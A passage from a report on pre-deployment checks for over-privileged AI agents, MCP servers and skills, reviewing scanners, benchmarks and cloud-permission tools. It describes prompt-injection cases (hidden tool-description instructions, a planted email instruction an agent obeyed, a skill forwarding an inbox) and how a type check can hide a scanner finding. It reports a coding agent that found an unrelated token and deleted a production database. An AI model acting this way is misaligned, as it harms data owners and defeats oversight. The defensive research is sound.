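The check for safe handling is also rough. Agent Audit multiplies its confidence by 0.20 if the code calls a function that quotes shell text properly, but it does the same for `isinstance`, which only checks the input's type. If the developer of the search tool added a check that `words` is text, the confidence would fall from 0.90 to 0.18, too low for Agent Audit to show the finding. The malicious search would still pass the check because it is also text.

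The configuration component reads nine MCP formats, including those of Claude Desktop and the code editors VS Code and Cursor. Seven rules cover overly broad file access, unverified server sources, secrets in environment variables, missing sandboxes, missing authentication, weak input schemas and too many servers. Four more check for attacks through servers, such as hidden instructions in a tool's description or two servers offering tools with the same name. A separate command can connect to a running server, request its list of tools and check their descriptions without calling any of them. This goes slightly beyond static inspection because the server's code has to run.

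Five privilege rules cover the operating-system account. They look for:

- background processes with elevated privileges
- accounts that can run commands as an administrator without a password
- CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a Linux privilege that carries much of an administrator's power
- access to the system's store of passwords
- programs started outside a sandbox

These rules and the one for broad file access come closest to checking for over-privilege. For the ticket agent, Agent Audit should report the file server's access to the home directory. It should also report the exposed ticketing token if the developer keeps it in the server's configuration. None of the published rules compares the grants with a description of the agent's task.

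Agent Audit marks a finding BLOCK if its confidence is 0.92 or above, WARN from 0.60 and INFO from 0.30, and hides the rest. The researchers set these thresholds by trial, so a confidence of 0.90 does not mean that nine in ten such findings are correct. In an earlier version, documented in Zhang's *agent-audit* (2026), BLOCK began at 0.90. Under the new threshold, a tool problem with an unadjusted confidence of 0.90 is WARN instead of BLOCK.

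The tiers are still useful when there are many findings. USC's *agent-audit*, the researchers' project page, reports a March 2026 scan of 18,899 skills from the ClawHub catalogue. Of the 13,947 findings, 1,996 (14%) were BLOCK. The scan flagged 47% of the skills with scripts and 17% of those without. Scripts may well be riskier, but the rules were also written mainly for code, so the scanner is probably better at finding problems in code than in written instructions.

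### Forty of 42 planted problems

Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 samples with 42 known problems. Some samples reproduce published flaws in agent frameworks, and others follow patterns from production code. Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 problems and raised six false alarms, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 87%. Semgrep and Bandit, two general-purpose code scanners, found 10 and 11 problems respectively with no false alarms, but neither found any of the MCP problems.

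The researchers built both the scanner and the benchmark. The result is good evidence that the rules catch the patterns they had in mind, but recall on unfamiliar projects could be much lower. In the comparison, Bandit's hits and misses add up to 37 problems instead of 42, and its recall of 29.7% matches the figure in the earlier version's documentation, which describes a test on only 19 samples. The researchers probably carried the old result over. If Bandit found 11 of the 42, its recall would be 26%, and Agent Audit's lead would hardly change.

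A bigger concern for permission checking is that only a minority of the 42 problems were about permissions, so the 95% does not measure how much over-privilege the scanner finds. Nineteen involved injected input or code execution, 14 involved data or authentication, and nine involved MCP configurations and components. Some of those nine were attacks, such as hidden instructions in tool descriptions.

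All six false alarms came from the rules for MCP configurations. Zhang and colleagues count nine MCP problems in one part of their paper and ten in another, and Agent Audit found all of them. Precision for these rules was therefore about 60%, compared with 87% overall. The sample is small, but the result suggests that judging whether a configuration is too broad is harder than finding dangerous code.

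Both misses were in a sample of TypeScript and Markdown files, outside the scanner's main focus on Python. One was a password in a Markdown file. The other was a background process that the first of the five privilege rules should have caught, but the researchers had not implemented the detection. A scanner can therefore list a rule without being able to detect everything the rule covers.

### Keyword matching in mcp-sec-audit

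*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a simpler method. The static part of its scanner, mcp-sec-audit, searches a server's Python code and tool descriptions for keywords and text patterns. It treats a call to `subprocess.run` as a sign of command execution and opening a file in write mode as a sign of file writing. The scanner adds up weighted confidence values for the capabilities it finds and converts the total into a risk level. It also gives general advice, such as giving a server read-only access to folders.

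Keyword matching can catch things that Agent Audit's tracing misses. In the archive-search example, it would find `subprocess.run` even if the developer had moved it to a helper function. But it would also flag a tool that runs one fixed, harmless command, because it doesn't check whether outside text reaches the call. Flagging such tools is often acceptable when the goal is to list what a server can do.

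Huang and colleagues ran the scanner on 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions. It flagged 367 of them, or 75%. They report a detection rate of 100% for samples with explicit signs of a capability, but that figure excludes the 124 samples that had no keywords for the scanner to match. The test did not measure false alarms, so a scanner that flagged every sample would have scored 100%.

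Even for these attacks, the scanner rated 92% of the samples low risk and the rest medium. Huang and colleagues suggest that a development team could automatically reject any server rated critical, but nothing in their tests reached that level. A team using this rule would have accepted every server in the tests, including one built to run an attacker's code.

Their last test used nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers, two written in Python and seven in JavaScript. The static part flagged both Python servers but gave all seven JavaScript servers a score of 0.0, because it could not analyse JavaScript. An owner could easily read that score as a clean result, so a scanner should report "not analysed" when it doesn't support a language.

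The scanner's dynamic part ran each of the nine servers in an isolated container, sent it malicious inputs and recorded which files, programs and network connections it used. The scanner flagged all nine, but none of them were harmless, so the test doesn't show whether the dynamic part would also flag safe servers.

The scores may not reflect the servers' flaws. Five of the JavaScript servers received exactly 60.7, although two demonstrated prompt injection, one offered malicious tools, one imitated another server's name and one used outdated packages. A misleading name or an old package would not normally produce the same behaviour as an injection attack. The identical scores probably reflect something the five servers had in common, such as the files and connections that a JavaScript server opens when it starts. Running a harmless JavaScript server would help test this. If it also scored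 60.7, the score would be weak evidence of a flaw.

### Two fields that are easy to misread

A skill's `allowed-tools` field pre-approves the tools it lists but doesn't block others. In Claude Code, the approval lasts from when the skill starts until the user sends the next message. Anthropic advises users to review a project's skills before trusting the project, because a skill can give itself broad pre-approval. Other agents may treat the field differently, and the Agent Skills standard, which defines the common format, labels it experimental.

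Suppose the ticket agent's developer adds a skill for writing the daily summary, and the skill's header lists ticket search and post message. The agent still has all seven tools and all nine grants, but a scanner that reads the list as a restriction would report that it has only the two tools it needs.

The opposite mistake is to report a skill without the list as unrestricted and advise the author to add one. If the author then lists every tool the skill might use, including the shell, the agent can run shell commands without asking and still has every permission it had before.

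Claude Code has another field, `disallowed-tools`, which does remove tools while a skill is active. It too stops applying when the user sends the next message, so a lasting restriction needs a deny rule in the settings. The field is not part of the common standard, and skills that contain it fail with an error when uploaded to Anthropic's Claude website. A skill meant to work across agents therefore has no standard field for restricting its tools.

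MCP annotations cause a different problem, because the server's author writes them and a missing label defaults to the cautious value. Besides the read-only and destructive labels, the annotations cover whether a call is safe to repeat and whether the tool interacts with the outside world.

A wrong or missing label can change the ticket agent's report. If the ticket-update tool is mistakenly labelled read-only and the scanner relies on that label, the low finding disappears. The scanner then finds three of the seven excess grants instead of four, so its recall falls from 57% to 43%. If the ticket-search tool has no labels, the scanner may apply the defaults and report that the tool can change or destroy tickets. That adds a false alarm about a tool the job needs, and precision falls from 80% (four of five findings) to 67% (four of six).

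Labels can still help if the scanner records where they came from. When the Model Context Protocol developers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. For a scanner, part of the answer is that some labels are more trustworthy than others. An author has little reason to call a harmless tool destructive, so an explicit warning is worth reporting. A "destructive" value that comes only from the default gives no information about the tool, and the report should mark it as unknown. A read-only label needs support from the tool's code or, better, from a token that cannot write, because the service enforces the token's limits regardless of the label.

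## How are credentials and connector permissions checked before deployment?

An agent can have more authority than its tool list shows, as with the ticket agent's unused deletion scope, because an outside service checks the credential attached to a request, not the host's settings. To establish the granted set, a reviewer has to find every credential the agent can use and check what the provider allows with each one.

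### Exposed secrets and excessive permissions

Secret scanners such as the open-source TruffleHog search files for text that looks like a password or key. A match means that somebody left a credential where other people or programs can read it, but it doesn't show whether the credential permits too much. The ticket agent's token could be stored securely and still carry the deletion scope.

The two tokens also need different fixes. For the protected token, the owner should remove the surplus scopes at the ticketing service, because the agent could still use the token if it were moved somewhere safer. The exposed token needs to be both moved and replaced, since anyone who has copied it can keep using the old one.

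### Where providers record permissions

How much a checker can learn from files depends on the type of credential:

| Credential | What files may show | What the provider can show | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud role | The whole policy, if the team keeps it with the code | Every policy attached to the role | Organisation-wide limits the reviewer has no right to view |
| OAuth token | The scopes an app requests | The scopes granted and the rights of the user who approved them | Either of these, if the service doesn't display it |
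| Database login | A user name, and sometimes the commands that set its rights | The database's current list of roles and rights | Little, for a reviewer with enough access |
| API key | The key itself | Sometimes its scope | Everything, if the provider offers no way to look it up |

Cloud policies are the easiest to read from files, but only on some clouds. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), developers can keep a program's permissions in the same repository as its code. On Google's and Microsoft's clouds, they usually assign permissions through separate commands or a web portal (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026, *Permissions on the Loose*). Even an AWS file may contain only the name of a managed policy, which AWS maintains and can change. In December 2021, AWS mistakenly added permission to read stored files to a managed policy that should have allowed access only to information about them. The customer's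 own files did not change, so a checker that read only those files would have missed the new permission.

OAuth is a standard that lets an app use someone's account without their password. The app receives a token whose scopes limit what it can do, but these scopes can be very coarse. In Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records, an app needs the `api` scope for almost any kind of data request, and the `full` scope requests all permissions, according to Salesforce's developer documentation. What the token can do also depends on the user who authorised it. Pylon's *What Salesforce integration architecture and permissions do you recommend?* (2026) specifies the `api` scope, two others that keep the connection open, and a user who can create, read and edit accounts and contacts but only read two other kinds of record. If an administrator authorised the same connector, the token would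 have the same scopes but could do far more.

Administrators authorise connectors because it is convenient. Backstory lists five permissions that its Salesforce connector requires, but recommends giving the connector's user the System Administrator profile. Salesforce's site for administrators calls that profile "the easiest way out" when setting up an integration. Salesforce also has a minimum-access profile for integrations, but some connectors don't work with its licence.

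According to Workato's *Salesforce* documentation, if a user leaves the connector's "Requested permissions" field blank, Workato sends no scope with its request, and Salesforce grants whatever the app's policies allow. A scanner that reads the blank field as "no permissions" could therefore greatly understate the connector's access.

For a database, the agent's files usually contain an address, a user name and a password, but a user called `readonly` may well be able to write. The team may also keep the commands that set up the user's rights, but an administrator could have changed those rights since, so the reviewer should query the database for the current ones. An API key is often a random string that doesn't reveal its scope. If the provider doesn't show the scope either, the scanner should report it as unknown, and the owner should replace the key with one whose limits they can confirm.

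### PrivLess, step by step

Yeboah-Duako and Datta built PrivLess to find excess permissions in serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. On AWS each function has a role, and the role's policy lists actions, such as reading a database table, and the resources on which the function may perform them. PrivLess works in four steps:

1. It finds each function's starting point, follows the code into other functions and modules, and records every call to AWS through Amazon's programming library.
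2. It looks up the permissions each call needs. AWS publishes no complete permission map, so the researchers combined several sources, including naming conventions, documentation and Amazon's list of valid permissions. The most reliable sources count for more when they disagree.
3. It expands wildcards in the policy. In S3, Amazon's file storage service, `s3:Get*` covers every action whose name begins with "Get", and `s3:*` covers every action there is.
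4. It adjusts the required permissions using the developer's policy, then subtracts them from the granted ones.

The map accounts for a call's inputs. Reading an older version of an S3 file requires a different permission from reading the current one, so PrivLess checks whether the code specifies a version.

In the last step, PrivLess drops any supposedly required permission that the policy doesn't grant, on the assumption that the application already works. It also keeps some granted permissions even though it found no call that uses them, if the function uses the same service at a similar level of access and no other function in the application needs the permission. This prevents false alarms about calls the analysis missed, but it can also hide real excess. For example, a function that reads a table in one way may keep an unused permission to read it in another.

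One of the study's applications has five functions, which create, list, fetch, update and delete tasks in a database table. All five share a policy that allows six actions, so together they have 30 grants. Each function makes only one kind of call and needs one permission, so 25 of the 30 grants (83%) are excess. For example, the function that lists tasks can also delete them.

### Excess in 789 applications

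Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran PrivLess on 789 AWS applications from public GitHub repositories, with 1,293 functions in total. It found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7%. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. In 89% of applications, all functions shared one policy, as in the task example. Applications that used only separate policies for each function had less excess, but PrivLess could still cut their permissions by an average of 41%, compared with 74% in applications that used only a shared policy.

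The 47.7% figure is probably too low. PrivLess counted only 59% of the 184 applications with wildcard actions as over-privileged, leaving out about 75. At most 20 of the 184 used a narrower wildcard, such as `s3:Get*`. The rest allowed every action in at least one service, which hardly any function needs. PrivLess may have found no AWS calls in some of the applications it left out, and so had nothing to subtract.

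The study found that 99.65% of all permissions could be removed, and that most of this excess came from wildcards. After wildcard expansion, the applications had 538,390 permissions but needed only 1,896, an average of about 680 granted and 2.4 required per application. The 184 applications with wildcards, less than a quarter of the total, held about 98% of the permissions. They averaged 2,878 permissions each, compared with 15 for the other 605.

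Suppose a function only needs to read files from S3. If its policy contains `s3:*`, which the study's case studies expand to 229 actions, 228 of them (99.6%) are excess. If the policy instead allows only reading and writing, one of the two actions (50%) is excess. A developer can fix either policy by editing one line. The 99.6% partly reflects how many actions Amazon offers, and that number is uncertain because the same paper gives it as 106 in another passage.

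The paper's counting method also inflates some of its results. In a photo application, 18 functions share a policy with 29 entries, which makes 522 grants. PrivLess would keep 22 permissions for every function. The paper reports a reduction from 522 to 22, or 95.8%, but that counts granted permissions once per function and required ones once per application. Counting both per function leaves 396 grants, a reduction of 24%. If the paper mixes the two counts in its totals for all 789 applications, the 99.65% reduction is too high as well.

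These totals also leave out which resources each permission covers. In 354 applications, at least one rule covered every resource in the account. A function that should read only one folder but can read every file the company stores is counted as having one permission, which is classed as necessary.

### Do the applications still work?

Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested the reduced policies on five applications. They deployed each with its original policy and its reduced one, both on AWS and in LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS on a local machine, and called the functions with the same inputs. One application failed to deploy anywhere. For the other four, the researchers report that PrivLess preserved the behaviour of 29 of 31 functions in LocalStack and 21 of 31 on AWS. Their detailed results divide up as follows:

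| Result | LocalStack | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Worked under both policies | 23 | 15 |
| Failed under both policies | 6 | 6 |
| Worked only under the original policy | 1 | 1 |
| Deployment problem prevented a comparison | 1 | 9 |

The low figure for AWS therefore comes almost entirely from deployment problems. The researchers count functions that failed under both policies as preserved, but these functions provide little evidence about the reduced policy. Of the functions that worked under the original policy, 23 of 24 in LocalStack and 15 of 16 on AWS also worked under the reduced one.

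One of the two failures was a regression. PrivLess had missed a call made through third-party code and removed the permission that call needed. The researchers attribute the other failure to random behaviour in the application. They also tried some of the removed actions, and AWS and LocalStack denied them all.

These results are encouraging, but the sample is small and leaves out a hard case, the photo application, which failed to deploy. Its login code uses AWS in a way that PrivLess could not follow. The researchers also assumed that calling a function once runs all its code. If a branch runs only after an error, it could need a permission that PrivLess removed, and the test would not reveal the problem.

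A team could use the same method on an MCP server that runs on AWS. Like the phone-app checkers, it would find only G \ C, the permissions that none of the server's tools use.

### Proving what a policy allows

Zelkova, an internal AWS tool, answers a different question. It turns policies into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formulas true. It can thereby establish whether one policy is more permissive than another, as *CloudSec* (2023) explains. Let P be an agent's policy and Q a limit that the security team has written. The solver looks for a request r such that:

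P allows r, and Q does not allow r

If the solver finds a request that P allows and Q does not, P exceeds the limit, and the request is an example of the excess access. For example, suppose Q allows the ticket agent to read current files in an S3 archive, and P allows `s3:Get*` there. The solver could return a request for an old version of a file, which only P allows. If the solver proves that no such request exists, P stays within the limit for every possible request, including requests for files that don't exist yet, whereas testing could never cover them all.

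The proof doesn't show what the agent needs, so a policy that lets it delete tickets will pass if the security team's limit includes deletion, even if the agent never needs to delete one. The comparison can rule out excess only when Q contains exactly the required permissions, and somebody has to work those out first. PrivLess could draft Q from the code, and the solver could then check that later versions of the policy stay within it.

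A correct proof about one policy can also mislead readers about what the agent can access, because AWS decides whether to allow a request by combining policies on the user or role, policies on the resource, and limits set by the organisation. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a newer tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that analyses these policy types together. PrivLess leaves out policies on resources, so it can miss access that they grant.

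Yeboah-Duako and Datta class AWS's IAM Access Analyzer as a tool that finds problems only after deployment. But automated reasoning can also check a draft policy, because a solver needs only the policy text. Coverage is a bigger practical limit. Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, notes that researchers have studied AWS policies extensively and Microsoft's Azure very little. An agent's ticketing and chat services may have no comparable tool.

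### MCP servers that don't check who is calling

An MCP server often holds one credential for an outside service and uses it for every request. The service can identify the server but not the agent or program behind the request. If the server doesn't check the caller either, any program that can reach it can use the credential's permissions without obtaining the credential. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion.

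MCPAuthChecker reads a server's code to find where each tool call begins, then follows the code to sensitive operations, such as running a command or contacting an outside service, and looks for an authorisation check on the way. Reading the code often can't show whether access is properly restricted. For example, the code may look safe because it checks whether somebody has logged in, but the login may belong to a different user who connected earlier. In unclear cases, MCPAuthChecker starts the server and calls the tool to see whether the call succeeds.

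The researchers found 2,846 of 6,137 servers vulnerable, or 46%. Their breakdown lists another 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Of the servers listed as either vulnerable or secure, 53% were vulnerable. In the researchers' own evaluation, the tool's recall for authorisation was 92% on Python code and 90% on JavaScript and TypeScript, with false-positive rates below 5%. About 1,280 servers had tools with no authorisation check. Most of the other vulnerable servers had checks that relied on an earlier login or didn't cover every call.

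The 46% figure describes the servers' code and doesn't show how many servers an attacker could reach. A server that accepts requests only from one agent on one laptop may be safe without a check. The researchers' smaller study of popular projects is better evidence of practical danger. Among 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars each, they found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Others had already reported similar problems in two of them.

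The published examples include a server for the chat service Slack and one for AWS cost data. Each logs in once with a powerful credential and uses it for every later request. Even if the ticket agent's own tools were narrow, another program could use a server like this to do whatever the server's credential allows. A permission report should therefore show each server's credential scopes, whether it accepts network connections, and whether it checks its callers. Narrowing the scopes limits the damage even when a server doesn't check its callers.

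### The Salesloft Drift token thefts

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to customers' other services, including Salesforce. Between March and June 2025 an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, then reached Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys. Researchers had warned that this kind of break-in could happen at IFTTT, which also stored broad tokens for its users.

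Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of hundreds of victims (Cloudflare, 2025). With the stolen credential, the attacker listed the types of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account and counted the accounts, contacts and users stored there. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests, and Cloudflare later found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text.

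A scan of Cloudflare's files could not have detected the theft, because the attacker took the tokens from Drift's vendor. The files might not have shown what the token allowed either, since that record is kept in Salesforce. A reviewer who queried Salesforce before connecting Drift could have learned that a website chatbot would be able to export every support case, and asked why. Neither Google's report nor Cloudflare's lists the token's scopes or the access Drift needed, so we can't tell how much of the access was unnecessary. A chatbot might need to look up a customer's earlier cases, but it probably would not need to export every case.

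Scanning for secrets could have reduced the harm. After the theft, Cloudflare wrote programs to search the support cases for its own tokens. Running the same search before the theft would have shown that anything able to read the cases could also obtain working keys.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. Its founder reports that a coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026 (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the hosting company, confirmed the deletion (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

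The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment, using the code editor Cursor, when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a Railway token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion request from the command line. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. Railway's interface deleted the volume immediately. Railway later recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

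Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no scopes. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that Railway didn't make this option obvious. These limits restrict where a token works, but apparently not what it can do there. A token limited to the test environment would have protected the production database. But if Crane needed to change domains in production, a token limited to production might still have deleted the volume.

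A scanner that read only the agent's tool list would have found a way to run commands but no Railway connector. A secret scanner could have found the token if it searched the unrelated file and recognised the format. Neither scanner would have shown that the token could delete production data, because only Railway had that information. Asking Crane, the token's owner, would not have helped, because Crane believed the token was only for domains. To predict the deletion, a reviewer would have had to notice that the agent could read the file and then check the token's access with Railway.

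## How can a checker know what an agent needs?

Railway could have told a reviewer that Crane's token could delete a production database, but not whether the agent needed that permission for its work. The required set, R, is the hardest of the three sets to establish because no settings file or outside service records it.

Owners describe jobs in ordinary language, which can leave an agent's needs unclear. "Keep the team informed about support tickets" might mean posting a daily summary, or it might include replying to customers. Needs also change from one request to the next, and some are rare. The ticket agent might have to search an archive only when a customer mentions an old case, so a checker might not find that need in either a short job description or a month of logs.

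A list of tools is only part of R, because an agent with exactly the right tools can still have too much access in other ways. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines least privilege at five levels. For the ticket agent, these levels cover which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which channel or ticket the call names, how much ticket text the tool returns, and how much authority the agent gives any agent that helps it.

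A checker can estimate R from four sources, and each tends to go wrong in its own way:

| Source | What it describes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Author's manifest | What a tool or skill may do for any of its users | Includes permissions that this agent doesn't need |
| Tool's code | What the tool is able to do | Treats every function as needed |
| A model's reading of the task | What a request seems to call for | Leaves out needed access and adds unneeded access |
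| Reviewer's decision | What a person wants the agent to do | Accepts a broad grant unchecked, or forgets a rare need |

### SkillGuard's manifests

Few skills declare what they need, so *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) generates the declaration automatically. A language model reads the skill's main instruction file and writes a manifest. The manifest lists capabilities, such as sending data to a website, and whether the host should allow each one, ask the user or deny it. It can also limit a capability, for example to files in the project folder. When the agent runs, SkillGuard compares each tool call with the manifest.

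To measure the generator's accuracy, two researchers independently wrote manifests for 23 skills and resolved their differences, which gave 171 permissions. The generator produced 194, of which 166 were correct, for a precision of 85.6% and a recall of 97.1%. Thirteen of its 23 manifests contained at least one unnecessary permission, and four lacked a necessary one. The unnecessary permissions typically came from text that mentioned an operation without telling the agent to perform it.

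The recall figure is probably too high, because the researchers wrote their reference manifests from the same instruction files that the generator read. If a script needs a permission that the instructions don't mention, both manifests will omit it and the comparison will count that as agreement. For example, one skill edits Word documents and uses a script to repack the finished file. The script starts another program to check the document and deletes the output if the check fails. The instruction file mentions neither step, so the manifest lacked both permissions and SkillGuard blocked the agent from finishing a legitimate edit.

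Pan and colleagues also tested the manifests against attacks that add harmful instructions to a skill. When the instructions were blended into the skill's normal text, SkillGuard reduced successful attacks from 45 to 32 out of 139. When they were more obvious, it reduced them from 46 to 30 out of 180. Every confirmation request was approved automatically, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks.

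Most of the attacks that had worked before still worked, typically because they used only permissions the manifest already declared. In one test, an email skill contained an added instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding a message requires the same two permissions as sending one. An email skill has to declare both, and the manifest didn't restrict who could receive the messages.

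SkillGuard's format allows constraints on a call's inputs, so an author who knew the permitted recipients could list them. This would be easy for the ticket agent, which posts to one known channel. Someone writing a general email skill can't list the recipients, because the right one depends on who is using the skill and what they have just asked for.

An author's manifest tends to be too broad for any one agent because it has to cover everything that any user might do with the skill. For example, an accurate manifest for an email skill would give an agent permission to send messages even if the agent only searches an inbox.

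### What code can show

A checker that reads code avoids the problem with the Word script. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) generated policies for 296 popular MCP servers from their code and documentation, using language models rather than a conventional code analyser. One model examined each server five times and drafted a list of capabilities with a reason for each, and a second model merged the drafts. The capabilities are broad, such as reading files, running commands or connecting to the network. The user narrows the policy to particular folders and web addresses when starting the server, and an isolated container enforces it.

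The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on few answers. Bühler and colleagues sent policies to the developers of 96 servers, and 71 never replied. Of the rest, 17 accepted the policy, four rejected it and four were still discussing it, so the accuracy is 17 out of 21. The reported recall of 100% means only that none of the developers who replied pointed out a missing capability.

Two of the researchers also wrote policies by hand for 48 servers, deciding whether each server needed each of 17 capabilities. The generated policies matched about 96% of these decisions (787 of 816) and were identical to the handwritten ones for 28 servers. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities that the generated policies omitted and six were capabilities that they added.

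The 96.5% score makes the generator look better than it is, because most of the decisions were easy. Few servers, for example, need a camera or Bluetooth. Servers in the full sample average about three of the four most common capabilities. If the 48 servers needed three or four capabilities each, a blank policy for every server would have scored about 80%, and the generator's 23 omissions would put its recall between 84% and 88%. The paper reports 96% recall and 94% precision, which is hard to reconcile with its own counts, because a generator that omits more capabilities than it wrongly adds should have lower recall than precision.

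Even a perfect policy of this kind would describe what the server does rather than what the agent needs, so, like PrivLess, it would fail to detect C \ R.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher accuracy, but on the easier question of which tools an agent has. Before deployment, the system reads the agent's code to list its possible tools. It then runs the agent in a controlled environment, with prompts written to trigger each tool, and keeps the tools that appear in the record of the run. A further search looks for tools that the code analysis missed. Across 500 test agents, every tool it listed was real (a precision of 100%), and it missed 0.3% of the tools that existed. All 500 agents drew on the same pool of 20 tools, so the test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tools than its size suggests.

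These figures measure whether the inventory is complete, which helps with G and C. AgenTRIM doesn't decide what the agent needs until the agent is running. By default, it labels tools that only read as low risk and tools that change something as high risk. When the agent proposes a high-risk tool, AgenTRIM exposes only the tools proposed for that step, and a second model decides whether the call fits the task so far. Low-risk tools stay available as a group. For the ticket agent, reading the home directory and reading the chat history would both count as low risk, so two of its seven excess grants would stay available on most steps.

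### SkillScope and the individual request

The sources so far describe a tool or skill once, for all its uses. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, instead judge one action under one request. In their definition, an action a is over-privileged for a request p if:

a is sensitive, and (p does not authorise a, or p does not need a)

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data elsewhere, running commands and making lasting changes. A request does not need an action if the skill can complete the request without it. The skill must still carry out the main steps, produce the effects the user asked for and meet the user's goal, but the result need not be identical to the one it would produce with the action.

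In their example, a skill analyses code repositories. One user asks for an analysis that includes details of the host computer and wants the report sent to the team's server, so collecting the details and sending the report are both justified. Another user asks only for a local summary of risky recent changes. If the skill does the same things for this user, it reads files that may contain secret keys and sends out a report that nobody asked it to share. The skill and its permissions are the same in both cases, so no inspection of the skill alone could classify these actions correctly for both users.

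The definition is slightly broader than G \ R because it also covers actions that the job needs but the request does not authorise. For example, a skill might have to read a stored key to log in to a service the user never mentioned. Under a strict reading of the request, this would count as over-privilege, even though the skill would break without that access.

SkillScope first inspects the skill without running it. It turns the skill's instructions and scripts into a graph of actions, such as "send report", and conditions, such as "if the user wants a copy". Links show the order of the steps, the data passed between them and which instruction starts which script. A language model then compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and flags the doubtful ones. This stage is designed to miss few excessive actions, even if it also flags harmless ones. In tests, it flagged 97% of the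 excessive actions, but about three in ten of the actions it flagged were harmless.

For each doubtful action, SkillScope follows the graph to find chains of steps that lead to it, and a model writes a user request to match each chain. It also creates simple test materials, such as a toy repository. SkillScope then runs the skill twice on the same request, once normally and once with the action removed or disabled. A model compares the two runs to decide whether the action was necessary, and separately judges whether the request authorised it.

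Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged. It found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and raised six false alarms, for a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%. When the researchers replaced the two runs with a model that judged necessity only by reading the skill, recall fell to 82% and precision to 77%, meaning that about a quarter of its reports were wrong.

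The replay can give wrong results because it removes only one action at a time. Suppose a skill can get the same report from a local file or from a server, and reads both. The skill would still work if either read were removed, so SkillScope would label both unnecessary, but removing both would break the skill.

SkillScope was also run on 68,312 public skills and confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590, or 9.6%. In a manual check of 300 of these, about 94% were correct. The rate is much lower than in the phone-app studies, but it counts actions that skills performed in tests, not permissions that agents held. A skill would therefore pass if it never used the extra scopes on an agent's token.

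### Planning the calls before they happen

If need depends on the request, a model could read each request and work out the necessary permissions before the agent starts. But on AuthBench, a benchmark described in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models withheld access that tasks required and granted access that they didn't. *FORTIS* (2026) tested whether ten models would choose suitably limited skills and tools from ordinary documentation, without labels showing which had more privilege. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning*, the models showed substantial over-privilege.

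In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) measures the effects of such mistakes. In the paper's method, a model uses the user's request and the full catalogue of tools to write a plan called an intent graph. The plan lists the steps, the tools allowed in each, any inputs the request specifies and any necessary order. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan. Since the model writes the plan before the agent reads any email or web page, a prompt injection in one of them can't add a tool to the plan.

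For example, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people invited to an event. The plan allows only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an attacker, and in the recorded run the agent obeyed. The audit would have blocked the email because the plan included no tool for sending it.

The tests used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, chat and banking tasks with planted attacks. Shavit compared several versions of the audit on 76 tasks that had played no part in its design:

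| Check | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks with a call flagged or blocked | Harmless tasks with a call blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Allowed tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and inputs | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, inputs and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and inputs, with the user's own data free to read | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

An attack counts as successful here once the agent takes a harmful step that does more than look up the user's own data. Under a stricter measure that counts any malicious call, the full audit cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%.

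The list of allowed tools provides most of the protection. Enforcing the order as well stops a few more attacks but nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks in which the audit blocks a call. When the audit checks tools and inputs, letting the agent freely read the user's own mail, files and calendar removes about half of the blocks without letting more attacks reach their harmful step. Allowing free reading assumes that reading does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. Shavit also tried having a second model review flagged calls. With free reading allowed, this review reduced the share of harmless tasks with a flagged or blocked call from 27.6% to 21.1% in a single set of plans, and the second model approved none of the flagged harmful steps.

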